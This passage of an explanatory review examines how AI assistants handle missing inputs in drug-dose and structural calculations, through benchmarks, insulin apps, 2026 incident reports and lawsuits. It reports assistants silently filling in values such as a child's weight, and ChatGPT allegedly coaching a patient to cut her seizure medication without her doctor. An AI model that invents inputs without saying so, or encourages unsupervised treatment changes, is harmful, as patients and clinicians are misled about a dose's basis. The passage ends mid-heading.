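Developers most often quote a different test, *MEDCALC-BENCH* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024). It contains 1,047 patient notes, each with a question that calls for one of 55 popular medical calculators. A numerical answer must fall within 5% of the reference answer, and a points score must match exactly. When the benchmark came out, GPT-4 got 20.8% right when it answered directly, 37.9% when it reasoned step by step, and 50.9% when it also saw a worked example.

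Despite its name, the benchmark contains little about drug doses. Its dosage category has 40 cases and only two calculators, one for converting a dose of one steroid to the equivalent dose of another and one for converting a patient's opioids to a total morphine equivalent. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence that a model can calculate a child's dose by weight.

It also has no missing numbers, by design. Khandekar and colleagues kept a real note only if it included every numerical input the calculator needs. A note could lack yes/no findings, as long as no more than half of all its inputs were missing. For ten of the points scores, clinicians wrote the notes. Under their instructions, they could leave out yes/no findings and had to vary which ones.

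The answer key treats every such omission as a no. For example, the Glasgow-Blatchford score estimates risk in patients with bleeding from the stomach or upper gut. It uses blood results, blood pressure and pulse, and adds 1 point for black stools and 2 each for fainting, liver disease and heart failure. If a patient's measurements are all normal and the note mentions none of these four findings, the reference answer is 0, but the true score could be as high as 7.

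Each reference answer comes with a written explanation that the finding is missing from the note and that the calculation therefore assumes it is absent. But the grade depends only on the final number. A model therefore gets full marks for treating four missing findings as absent without saying so, and no marks for replying "between 0 and 7, depending on four things the note doesn't mention".

A better answer key could have used the labels from an earlier stage, when GPT-4 extracted the findings from the notes and could mark each one true, false or "Not Mentioned". One example in the paper's supplement is a 70-year-old man with pneumonia whose note doesn't say whether he was confused. His other findings give him 3 points on the CURB-65 severity score, and confusion would add a fourth. GPT-4 recorded confusion as "Not Mentioned", but the scoring rule treats that label as a no and gives him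 exactly 3. His actual score could be 3 or 4, though both fall in the same severity category, which usually starts at 3.

Unlike MedCalc-Bench, ClinDet-Bench doesn't assume that an unmentioned condition is absent. One of its undeterminable cases describes a 65-year-old man with atrial fibrillation and a normal blood pressure reading, but doesn't say whether he has a history of stroke, diabetes, heart failure or high blood pressure. His CHADS2 score could be anything from 0 to 5, so the correct choice is "Unable to determine". By MedCalc-Bench's convention, his score would be 0. A model can't satisfy both tests unless someone tells it which convention applies.

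Doctors don't list every disease a patient doesn't have, so when a full admission note doesn't mention a stroke, the omission often means there was none. In a two-line message to an assistant, the same omission may mean only that the sender was in a hurry. The text alone doesn't show whether anyone checked, so treating unmentioned conditions as absent suits some sources much better than others. An assistant that treats a hurried message like a complete admission note will fill in missing inputs without saying so, and MedCalc-Bench would mark those answers as correct.

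### What the audits found

Several teams have rechecked MedCalc-Bench's reference answers. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, had five copies of a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent recompute each answer without seeing the original. The agents could search the web and run code, and were told to answer "N/A" rather than infer a missing input. The team accepted a new answer if at least four of the five agreed. They concluded that at least 27% of the original answers were probably wrong or could not be computed from the note.

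Physicians then worked through 50 cases without seeing either answer. They agreed with the recomputed answers 74% of the time and with the originals 20% of the time. The team picked these 50 from the cases where the two answers differed most, so the 20% doesn't measure the accuracy of the whole benchmark. Even so, Ye and colleagues estimate that the original answers made leading models look 16 to 23 percentage points worse than they were. Their change to the grading matters as much here as the corrections do, because a model now gets credit for "N/A" when the note doesn't contain enough information.

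The 2026 audit *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* found more than 20 errors in the code of the calculators that produce the benchmark's reference answers. One conversion factor for fentanyl patches, a strong opioid, was 0.13 where current US guidance gives 2.4, so the reference answer understated the drug's morphine equivalent about 18-fold. In the code for the Charlson index, which grades a patient's other illnesses, "liver disease" was misspelled. As a result, the calculator treated patients with liver disease as if they didn't have it and gave them no points for it, without showing an error message.

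The same audit tested how much of the difficulty lies in remembering formulas. GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, got 51.9% of 1,100 cases right from memory and 81.5% when the prompt included the calculator's specification. GLM-4.7 improved from 36.0% to 85.5% on a sample of 275 cases. The audit then gave GPT-5.2 the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V still got wrong with its best prompt, and GPT-5.2 solved 140 of them. Its overall score would be about 95% if it also solved every case GLM-4.6V got right, but nobody checked this. The audit attributed 19 of the remaining 58 errors to faulty reference answers or grading and 29 to GPT-5.2, and left 10 undecided.

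*From Scores to Steps* reported lower scores instead. It removed 108 faulty entries and then graded each step separately, so a right answer reached by wrong steps no longer counted. GPT-4o's score fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. A language model did the grading, and the choice of grader can also shift such scores.

A single MedCalc-Bench percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows which version of the answers the testers used, whether the model had the formula, and whether the testers graded the steps. The same model can score 36% or 85% depending only on whether it had the formula. A higher score also doesn't measure whether the model notices a missing input, except where the graders accept "N/A".

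### Newer tests still leave the gaps out

The most recent result is from Zhong, Luo and colleagues' *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (October 2026). They used GPT-5.5 to write a calculator program for each of the 55 tasks and trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to extract the inputs from the notes. On a corrected version of the benchmark, the combination got 86.7% of 1,100 cases right, compared with 62.7% for the best prompting method without the calculators.

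Much of the remaining difficulty was in reading the note. The small model extracted 97.5% of individual inputs correctly, but the calculators have about six inputs each. If errors occurred at random, all six would be right in only about 86% of cases, which is very close to the system's final score.

The extraction model's instructions require it to return an empty value for a required input that the note does not support, and "false" for a yes/no criterion that is absent. They don't specify whether a criterion that the note never mentions counts as absent. On this benchmark, a model can earn the mark by treating it as absent, so a high score is not evidence that the model distinguishes unmentioned criteria from those recorded as absent.

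In July 2026, Zhao, Hou and colleagues published *MedCalc-Pro*, a harder test with 2,268 cases and 77 calculators. Some cases need several calculators at once, or need the result of one as an input to another, and the question may state only a clinical aim, such as assessing stroke risk. To find new cases that need several calculators at once, the team searched about 180,000 published patient descriptions for ones that gave the names and values of more than one score. They found 3,517, but only 92 had enough information to compute every score.

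Doctors had evidently obtained those scores, so the inputs once existed, but most of the write-ups didn't include enough of them to repeat the calculation. Khandekar and colleagues had the same problem in 2024. Their collection also held about 180,000 notes, but they found no usable notes for 21 of the 55 calculators. Both projects used automated filters for part of the sorting, and these may have missed some suitable notes. Still, the figures suggest that missing inputs are common in written cases, and that both teams removed many such cases before testing.

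Zhao and colleagues also built an agent that checks whether every required input is present before it runs a calculator. If one is missing, the agent rereads the record. Rereading helps when the model has overlooked a value, but if the record never contained it, someone has to ask for it.

### When the model is free to ask

In June 2026, Han, Young and colleagues tested this on a different task in *PSEBench*. Minnesota hospitals must report 29 kinds of serious event, such as certain surgical errors, and staff must decide from an incident description whether the rules apply. The model being tested receives the description and the policy text. It can then give a verdict or question a second model, GPT-5.2, which stands in for the hospital's records. GPT-5.2 has the facts of the case and answers "unknown" to anything beyond them.

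In 1,362 of the 5,074 cases, the researchers removed one or more facts so that the event could be either reportable or not. Two patient-safety experts reviewed 30 of these and agreed that 29 could not be decided from the description. In these cases, a model should always ask for the missing facts. The table shows how often each of the 15 models asked nothing, how well its questions matched the missing facts on a scale from 0 to 100, and how often its final verdict was right.

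| Model | Asked nothing (%) | Match of questions to missing facts | Right verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 | 77.4 | 92.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0 | 77.6 | 89.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.0 | 77.3 | 91.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0 | 76.2 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 75.0 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.6 | 69.3 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.2 | 71.6 | 79.2 |
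| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.2 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.1 | 71.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.5 | 61.0 | 57.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 82.0 | 53.5 | 42.9 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 (70B) | 98.8 | 56.6 | 42.2 |
| MedGemma (27B) | 99.7 | 37.5 | 38.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 (8B) | 99.9 | 0.0 | 34.9 |

The strongest models usually asked at least one question. The three that did worst on this measure almost never asked any. They were the models their developers had specialised for medicine, which a hospital might well expect to be the safer choice.

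Llama-3.1-8B scores well in the first column and poorly in the others because it asked questions more or less regardless of the case. Its scores imply that it asked in roughly two-thirds of the cases where no fact was missing, compared with about 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A test that counted only questions would rank the Llama model above GPT-5.5.

Right verdicts can also be misleading. GPT-5.5 asked something in 84.0% of these cases but reached the right verdict in 91.9%, so in at least 7.9% of them, more than 100 cases, it was right without asking for anything. For GPT-OSS-120B, the share is at least 45%. Those verdicts were guesses that happened to match the hidden fact, and they had a fair chance of doing so because only two answers were likely.

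That is one reason to expect worse results in a calculation, since a child's weight guessed from age is usually more than 10% off. A second reason is that the model had the policy text in its prompt and could check the description against a written list of conditions, whereas someone who asks for a dose seldom attaches the formula, so the model has to remember which inputs it needs. The model may also be more likely to fill the gap in a calculation, because a child's weight has an obvious default and whether a surgeon left a sponge behind does not.

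Three skills from the task do carry over: noticing that a rule depends on a fact nobody has supplied, choosing to ask, and asking for the right thing. Models seem to be improving at the first two. GPT-5 asked nothing in 26.2% of cases, and its successor GPT-5.5 asked nothing in 16.0%. GPT-5.5 was only slightly better at asking for the right thing, as its questions scored 77.3 for matching the missing facts, compared with 75.0 for GPT-5.

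The test was easier than work on a ward. The missing fact was always available and the simulated records supplied it immediately, whereas a nurse may not know the patient's weight or may answer a different question than the assistant asked. The descriptions were synthetic, modelled on Japanese incident reports, and Han and colleagues note that real reports are messier and full of odd abbreviations. The models in the table are no longer the newest, however, and a current one may ask more reliably. Even the best of those tested, in the easiest conditions, reached a verdict in about one case in eleven without asking for a fact that could have reversed it.

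## Using an assistant for doses: recorded harm and professional guidance

Tests that deliberately remove facts show how a model handles missing information, but not how often real prescribers leave information out or whether anyone has been harmed as a result. There is some evidence on how often prescribers do this. Whether it has caused harm is much harder to determine, because the AI cases that drew attention in 2026 either involve a different failure or report a wrong dose that could have several causes.

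### How often the weight is missing

*Weight plays a role in pediatric prescriptions* (Briand, 2024), an article for US pharmacists, describes a study of 115 antibiotic prescriptions for children. Of these, 45 (39%) lacked the child's weight, a diagnosis code or both. The diagnosis matters because guidelines recommend different doses of the same antibiotic for different infections. Some of the 45 may have lacked only the code, so the share without a weight could be lower than 39%. The sample is also small.

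Sarah Oprinovich, one of the researchers, told Briand that the prescribing software was sending many of the weights in the background of the file, usually with the vital signs, where a pharmacist was unlikely to notice them. Other pharmacies' systems have no field for a child's weight. An assistant that reads only the visible prescription would also miss a weight in the background, but if it could search the whole file, it might find the weight and not need to ask or guess.

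The other 70 prescriptions had both a weight and a diagnosis code, yet 42 of them were outside the recommended dosing, most often too low. Recording both doesn't ensure that the dose is right, but it lets someone check it. For the 45 incomplete prescriptions, a pharmacist could not finish the check without finding the missing information. An assistant that filled in a typical weight would appear to have finished the check, even though the patient's actual weight was still missing.

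Wrong weights seem to be a smaller problem than missing ones. In *Assessing frequency and risk of weight entry errors in pediatrics*, Hagedorn, Kirkendall and Kouril (2017) looked for mistyped weights in children's electronic records using a trigger tool, software that searches records for signs of a possible error. Dosing errors were rare and most likely in urgent and emergency care. A charted weight is therefore usually a much better input than a guess, though it is worth rechecking in an emergency department.

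Records can also be wrong about which drugs a patient takes. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Lessons from Event Reports* describes a hospital pharmacist who found two drugs for preventing strokes and heart attacks on the medication list of a patient who was taking neither. The next day she found three blood-pressure drugs and a contraceptive on a second patient's list that nobody had prescribed for that patient. An assistant checking a new drug for interactions would treat those entries as facts, and computing bounds would not help because nothing on the list looks unknown.

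None of these figures measures how often clinicians leave an input out of a message to an assistant. Omissions may well be more common in these messages than in prescriptions, because a prescription starts from a form with fields to fill in and a chat box has none. The pharmacy study can't be used to estimate how large the difference is.

### Insulin apps that calculated with blanks

Dose software was filling in missing inputs before people asked chatbots about medicines. In *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose*, Huckvale, Adomaviciute and colleagues (2015) tested 46 apps that suggest a dose of rapid-acting insulin. Of these, 27 would calculate a dose with one or more values missing, and 13 treated a missing blood glucose reading as zero.

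Most of the apps added two amounts:

meal dose = carbohydrate in the meal ÷ carbohydrate factor

correction = (current glucose − target glucose) ÷ sensitivity factor

The carbohydrate factor is the number of grams that one unit of insulin covers, and the sensitivity factor is how far one unit lowers blood glucose. Suppose somebody is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate, and one unit covers 10 g and lowers glucose by 2 mmol/L. Their glucose is 14 mmol/L and their target is 6. They need 6 units for the meal and 4 for the correction, 10 in all. If they leave the glucose field empty and the app treats it as zero, the correction becomes minus 3 and the app suggests 3 units, which will leave their glucose high.

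Even a crude input check would have caught this, because no user has a blood glucose of zero. But 24 of the apps did not check the user's entries at all, and only one refused to finish a calculation when a value was extreme. Paid apps did no better, since 17 of the 25 calculated with missing values, compared with 10 of the 21 free ones.

A language model is more likely to fill in the missing value with an ordinary one. If it assumed a glucose of 6, it would suggest 6 units, which is a normal dose for that meal but 4 units too few. If the person's glucose was 3, the same 6 units would be 1.5 too many for someone whose blood sugar was already low. The range check that catches a zero would accept the 6 in both cases.

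Users had little chance of spotting the fault. Only 14 of the apps displayed their formula, and Huckvale and colleagues point out that people who find arithmetic hard are the most likely to want a calculator and the least able to notice when its answer looks wrong. By October 2014, people had downloaded the apps at least 105,000 times. Developers had updated 18 of the 41 apps still on sale, and those updates had fixed one known problem.

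The researchers tested only software, and they say their study is not evidence of actual harm. However, in a 2019 survey, *Popular Diabetes Apps and the Impact of Diabetes App Use*, 29 of the 120 people with type 1 diabetes who calculated insulin doses with an app said it had given wrong ones. A blank field could explain some of those, but so could a typing mistake or a bad formula.

Developers still build calculators like those in the 2015 study. *Mobile App for Assisting Patients With Type 1 Diabetes* (Mohamed-Jawad, Mikhael and Alidrisi, 2026) describes a new one for patients in Iraq that also adjusts the dose for physical activity. Activity is one more value the user might leave out, and the developer has to decide what the app does when it is missing.

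### Four AI cases from 2026

#### OpenEvidence and a heart drug

OpenEvidence is an AI tool that answers clinicians' medical questions. The company's figures for its reach range from an estimated 40% of physicians, in an article by Spichak, to almost two-thirds of US physicians, in *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026). The second article describes work by Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues, who tested OpenEvidence on medication questions. The tool recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart drug, and when asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarised research that did not apply. Neither finding involved an injured patient.

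A missing input could produce an overdose like this one, because the right dose of some heart drugs depends on the patient's weight or kidney function. A tool could also make this error by misreading a dosing table or using a figure from a study of different patients, and OpenEvidence did sometimes apply the wrong research, as in its answer about miscarriage. We can't tell from the size of the dose which of these happened. The case is therefore weak evidence that assistants fill in missing inputs without saying so, though it is good evidence that a specialised medical tool can get a dose badly wrong.

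#### Bowen Wan

*Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) reports on a lawsuit that the family of Bowen Wan filed against OpenAI in October. Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had epilepsy and died of a seizure. Her family alleges that ChatGPT had coached her on how to lower the dose of her medication. No court has ruled on the claims.

Some of the messages are public. Wan also took an antidepressant. ChatGPT helped her write to her doctor asking for a lower dose and suggested she could "start microdosing". When she asked about cutting pills without telling the doctor, it reportedly said she could, and called this a form of "self-initiated dosage adjustment" that some doctors tolerate. Several medical professionals told the *New York Times* they had never heard the term.

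Those messages contain no calculation, so the model had no number to invent. Calling the doctor's opinion the missing input would stretch the term to cover almost any bad medical advice. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT encouraged a patient to change her treatment without supervision, and asking for her weight or current dose would not have made that safe.

#### Scott Winters

CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes a lawsuit, filed in July, that has less to do with doses. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that came before a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. He survived. OpenAI responded that the chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals.

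The alleged reassurance resembles a premature answer, since ChatGPT could have given it without asking about relevant symptoms. The allegation alone doesn't establish that, and it involves no dose. A court would need to see which symptoms Winters described, what ChatGPT asked him and whether a further answer should have changed its advice.

#### Doximity's dose test

In October, Doximity, a US company that sells AI software to clinicians and hospitals, released its own research on dosing. The company reported that general-use AI models made many dosing errors and that its new dose-verification tool, DoseCheck, did better, according to *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026). The result was useful to Doximity commercially. *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems* (Landi, 2026) describes clinical reliability as a major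 part of how the company competes and cites the launch of DoseCheck as an example.

A commercial interest doesn't make the result false, and the Wisconsin study, which wasn't tied to a rival product, also found a dangerous dose. But a vendor chooses the questions and decides what counts as correct. If the test accepts only a number as an answer, an assistant that replies "What does the patient weigh?" gets no credit, even when the question left out the weight. A hospital considering a purchase based on such a test should ask the vendor how many questions were incomplete and how it graded clarifying questions. Without that information, the hospital can't tell how many wrong doses came from the assistant filling in a missing value without saying so.

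### Why incident reports miss a silent fill

Suppose a nurse gives the 14 kg six-year-old 300 mg because an assistant assumed a weight of 20 kg. A colleague notices and files a report. The report will probably include the drug, the dose given and the child's measured weight, and its obvious category is "wrong dose". A reviewer could reasonably conclude that the nurse had miscalculated.

To recognise a silent fill, the reviewer would need to see that the nurse's message gave no weight and check whether the reply mentioned 20 kg. If the assistant used a calculator, the weight may appear only in the arguments of the tool call. All of these records are in the chat service, and there is no reason for an ordinary incident form to include them.

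The conversation is even harder to obtain when the user is a patient. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, describes people in the UK pasting test results and medication lists into commercial chatbots, where the safeguards for data held by the NHS don't apply. The AI company may well keep the text. Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, a newsletter for clinicians, reports that OpenAI can now use conversations about a patient's linked health records to improve its models, unless the patient switches this off. But a hospital investigating an overdose doesn't have those conversations. Wan's became public because her family sued. By 2025 she was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week, so searching even a complete log for one missing number can take a lot of work.

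Doses that are too small are even less likely to lead to an incident report, because their effects don't look like the result of an error. If an assistant assumes too low a weight for a child and the antibiotic fails, the next doctor sees an infection that didn't clear and prescribes another drug. In the insulin example, the person who took 6 units instead of 10 sees a high reading a few hours later and may blame the meal.

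Many undisclosed guesses about missing inputs also do no harm. A nurse could therefore rely on an assistant's guesses for months, and have good reason to trust it, before treating a child for whom the guess was dangerous.

For these reasons, the lack of a clearly documented case is only weak evidence that the failure is rare, and it isn't evidence that the failure is common. Huckvale and colleagues similarly warned that insulin apps could cause harm unnoticed because they fell outside the usual systems for reporting it. Spichak finds that clinical AI tools still lack independent evaluations and real-world data on whether they improve patients' outcomes.

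When an assistant is involved in a dosing error, hospital staff could, at little cost, attach the user's message, the reply and any tool-call arguments to the incident report. The report form could also include a question about whether the user had supplied every required input. Many hospitals could then distinguish, for the first time, between arithmetic errors and errors in which the assistant filled in a missing value without saying so, at least for the assistants they run themselves.

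### What current guidance asks of clinicians

Much of the advice to clinicians is about responsibility. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, published a policy on AI in April 2024. Its central statement, quoted by Ashoo (2026) in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, is that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". The Federation accepts that a physician may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but still expects the physician to interpret the output and justify the decision.

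Ashoo, a physician, doubts that doctors can reliably do this, because a growing body of research suggests that they often miss errors in medical information written by AI. Missing inputs are easier to handle, since a doctor can check whether the message included a weight without understanding the model. The difficulty is remembering to check, and a statement about responsibility doesn't help with that.

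According to Seugling, CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, updated its guidance on annual wellness visits on 25 November 2026. AI may collect a patient's history and reconcile the medication list, with a clinician reviewing each. CMS doesn't currently accept AI for weight, blood pressure and other routine measurements, so a person has to take them. The guidance isn't about calculating doses, but the same principle would rule out an invented weight.

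KevinMD's *4 questions to ask about enterprise ai drug dosing* (2026) addresses the problem more directly. It tells organisations choosing dosing software that the most effective tools "prompt clinicians for missing context" and show uncertainty instead of giving a single recommendation. This is sound advice, but it comes from an opinion piece, which has no authority over what a tool must do. It is also written for buyers, and doctors have to use whatever their hospital bought.

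Other advice is about checking the answer, such as Bergsbaken's recommendation to use AI tools "in tandem with other resources". A clinician who checks the dose against a second source will catch a bad formula or a misread table, but will catch a weight the AI tool invented only by entering the patient's real weight.

Huckvale and colleagues suggest that patients who won't give up an insulin app should double-check what they enter, agree a maximum dose with their clinician, and ignore any app recommendation above it. The maximum protects against the worst overdoses but does little about missing inputs filled in without the patient's knowledge, because these seldom produce a dose that high.

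Connecting the assistant to the patient's record should leave fewer inputs missing. In early December 2026, OpenEvidence offered any US practice a free version that does this. Seugling notes that the announcement gave no accuracy data and advises clinicians to compare the data the tool pulled with the chart itself. This matters most for values that change, such as weight and creatinine. A child's weight that was recorded correctly last year may be wrong for today's dose.

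The most practical advice on a missing weight comes from pharmacists discussing ordinary prescriptions in Briand's article. Brenda Denson, who trains pharmacists at a children's hospital in Alabama, says pharmacists should not dispense some drugs without knowing the child's weight. These include sedatives, drugs that may relax the muscles and some seizure medicines. Jake Galdo asks parents what their child weighs. If they don't know, he tells them the weight range the dose is right for and asks them to check at home and call him if the child's weight is outside it.

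Galdo's reply is a conditional answer. If a rule allows 10 to 15 mg/kg, a dose of 240 mg suits any child between 16 and 24 kg, and a parent can check the child's weight on a bathroom scale. The parent of the 14 kg child would see that the weight is outside the range and know to call before giving the medicine. A conditional answer is less suitable for the drugs on Denson's list, because a parent who forgets to check the weight could do serious harm.

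### A short checking routine

These pieces of advice fit together into a routine for any dose that comes from an assistant:

1. Before asking, look up the dosing rule in the drug's label or a formulary and list the inputs it needs.
2. Give the assistant each value with its unit and, if it can change, its date. Write "unknown" for any you don't have.
3. Compare the reply with your list. If it uses a value you didn't supply, find out where that value came from.
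4. Work backwards from the dose to the input it implies, and compare that with the patient.
5. If an input is still missing, get it before giving the drug, or establish that the dose is right for every plausible value.

The list of inputs has to come from the label because a model that leaves an input out of a calculation may also leave it out when asked to list what the calculation requires. Writing "unknown" tells the model that an input is missing, but the tests with removed findings suggest that such a warning reduces guessing without stopping it.

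When the reply gives only a dose, the reader can work backwards to the weight the assistant used. If the rule is 15 mg/kg and the answer is 300 mg, the assistant must have used 20 kg, and a clinician looking at a very thin six-year-old has reason to doubt that weight. The same method works for kidney function. For the 80-year-old woman with a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL, a reported clearance of 41 mL/min implies a weight of about 70 kg. If nobody told the assistant her weight, 70 kg is probably a default, because it is a round and familiar number.

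This check recovers only one hidden value at a time, and it can't recover a weight from a capped dose. It also assumes that the assistant used the right dosing rule. A dose of 300 mg could come from a correct weight of 15 kg and a mistaken rule of 20 mg/kg. The clinician should still question the dose in that case, but the mistake would be in the rule rather than the weight.

The routine takes a minute or two, which is too long for every question but worthwhile for a drug that could stop a child breathing. The drugs on Denson's list are a sensible place to start, along with insulin and any drug whose dose depends on kidney function. Seugling summarises a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* which argues that a clinician's errors and a chatbot's errors add up instead of cancelling out. A silent fill happens when the clinician makes the error of leaving out the weight and the model makes the error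 of guessing it, so the clinician can prevent it by supplying the weight.

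## Using an assistant for structural loads and financial sums

A drug's label usually names the few inputs that a dose depends on. The size of a beam or foundation depends on more inputs, several of which describe the site or the rest of the building. Someone who asks an assistant for a beam size will probably give the span, but may not think to mention what the room is for or whether a wall stands on the beam. People with financial questions also leave out facts, often ones they take for granted, such as the country they live in.

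### What structural questions leave out

The table lists the inputs that users most easily forget, with the usual textbook default for each. A given model may use other values.

| Missing input | Usual default | What happens if the default is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the space | Home or office | The beam is too weak for storage, a gym or a crowd |
| Support conditions | Resting freely on a support at each end | A cantilever is far too weak; a beam with fixed ends is heavier than it need be, but its end connections are too weak |
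| Load path (what else rests on the part) | Only the floor the user mentioned | The beam is too weak if it also carries a wall, a roof or another beam |
| Ground | Firm soil | The foundation is too small on soft clay or loose fill |
| Wind | A sheltered inland site | The frame is too weak on a coast or a hilltop |
| Governing code | The rules of whichever country the model's text favours | The error can go either way |

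Most of these defaults err on the unsafe side, because they describe an ordinary building and the exceptions usually carry heavier loads. A brick wall 2.4 m high and half a brick thick weighs about 5 kN per metre. On the 6 m floor beam from the earlier example, it would add about 30 kNm to the bending moment of 48.6 kNm. Wind pressure rises with the square of wind speed, so a design speed of 26 m/s gives 40% more pressure than 22 m/s. If the soil can bear only half the assumed pressure, the foundation needs twice the area.

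Assuming a heavier roof is not always safe, because a roof's weight helps hold it down in a storm. An assistant that assumes tiles when the roof is sheet metal may conclude that the roof will stay on when it could lift off.

The effect of guessing the wrong design code is harder to predict. With the usual US loads and safety factors, the same beam would have to resist about 58 kNm in a home, well above the European figure. In an office, the two codes give almost the same figure, about 68 and 69 kNm.

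### Tests on beams, frames and statics

Early tests checked whether models could do the mechanics at all. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*, gave the open-weight model Llama 3.3 eight simple beam problems, moved the loads along the beam, and ran each version 500 times. On beams supported at both ends, the model's accuracy averaged 87.1% with one point load and 73.1% with a short distributed load added. With some loads on an overhanging beam, it was right less than 10% of the time. In one wrong answer, it split a load equally between two supports, although the load was directly over one of them. When the model instead wrote code for a structural analysis program, its accuracy exceeded 99%.

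*Integrating Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis* (Liang, Talebi Kalaleh and Mei, 2025) used the same approach on 20 frame problems. GPT-4o solved all of them and Llama 3.3 solved 30%. A later system, described in *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2026), divides the work among several agents and consistently exceeded 90% on its own set of 20 frames.

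Assistants had more trouble with drawings. In STRUCTURE magazine, Dowell and Shajihan describe giving GPT-5 sketches of five structures that can't be solved using equilibrium alone, and trying each one three times. It read the lengths, loads and supports correctly but often got the answer wrong, sometimes on a problem it had solved in another attempt. In *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability*, Culleton and Chang (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 solved all 25 text problems but only 17 after they had redrawn the problems as diagrams. ChatGPT had written the text problems itself, so the perfect score on them overstates its ability.

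Current models have largely overcome these difficulties, at least when the problem is in text. Yang and Wang tested 14 models without tools in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026). GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 of their hardest mechanics problems in each of three runs, and four models solved all 52 of the standard ones.

All of these problems included every input. Liang's team even instructed the model to assume that supports sit at height zero and that frames have no diagonal members, unless the description included different details. Those defaults are reasonable for textbook frames, and engineers chose them in advance. A high score under these conditions doesn't show what a model would do if the user forgot to mention the supports.

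### The nearest test of a missing engineering input

Yang and Wang's study also includes 20 pairs of problems, each with a sound version and a flawed one. The flaw is missing data, contradictory data, physically impossible data, a structure that is free to move, or a false premise. Each reply had to end with a status, "solved" or "cannot solve". A second prompt warned the model to check for such flaws and offered the status "flawed". In a separate task, the models looked for a wrong step in a worked solution. The table gives the results for the 13 models that took these tests.

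| Model | Wrong steps found (of 21) | Flawed problems rejected, no warning (of 20) | Flawed problems rejected, warning (of 20) | Sound problems rejected, warning (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 21 | 18 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 21 | 16 | 20 | 1 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 20 | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| Fable 5.1 | 20 | 14 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 21 | 13 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 21 | 13 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21 | 13 | 19 | 0 |
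| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21 | 12 | 20 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 19 | 8 | 17 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 7 | 15 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 21 | 6 | 17 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 3 | 17 | 2 |

The models rejected 143 of the 260 flawed problems (55%) without a warning and 239 (92%) with one. The warning had little downside for most models, so someone who asks an assistant for a structural calculation should tell it to check for missing data first.

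These figures don't give the rate for missing data, because the study doesn't break them down by type of flaw. The models also couldn't ask questions. A reply that named the gap, assumed a value and reported "solved" counted as a failure, although an engineer might find it useful. Of 23 failures by Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, 11 stated the flaw. But among the seven models that were best at hard mechanics, 25 of 43 failures showed no sign that the model had examined the flawed statement.

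A user can also miss a flaw that the assistant has pointed out. In 30 harder pairs, Yang and Wang changed one value or assumption so that the problem became impossible. In one problem, for example, the end of a beam was said to have moved down when the loads would lift it. The same three models failed to reject 12 of their 90 flawed problems. In 11 of the 12, the reply described the error, solved a corrected problem and still gave the status as "solved". Five of these replies mentioned the correction only in the prose, where software that reads the structured answer would miss it. AI raters classified the replies, and no human expert checked the labels. A single run is a poor guide to how often a model rejects flawed problems, since Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 in its first three runs and only 12 in a later one.

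Missing inputs also turned up in studies that were testing something else. *OptiMind* (2025) concerns optimisation problems, such as assigning aircraft to routes at the lowest cost. One published problem gave two of the costs followed by "and so on". OpenAI's o-series models made up reasonable values for the missing data and carried on. The researchers then added those values to the question and checked the result by hand. This was a sensible way to repair a test set, but an airline that received the same answer would have a plan based on invented costs.

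*DrafterBench* (2025) gave models incomplete instructions for revising civil-engineering drawings. The models tended to ask the user for the missing details or put in a placeholder. Both counted as errors because the task required models to record the gap and continue without a human. The low scores on incomplete instructions are therefore not evidence that models fill in missing details without telling the user.

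*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes a structural design system with written rules for ambiguous or missing inputs. The rules require it to ask about ambiguous wording instead of guessing, and to combine two or more missing parameters into a single query. One combined query saves the engineer time, though parts of it may be unnecessary. The paper tests how robust the system is to this kind of input, but the results are little evidence of how a general chatbot without such rules would perform.

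No one seems to have run the simplest experiment, which is to delete the support conditions or the use of the room from a complete beam problem and count how many models' replies request the missing information.

### The steel poles that bent

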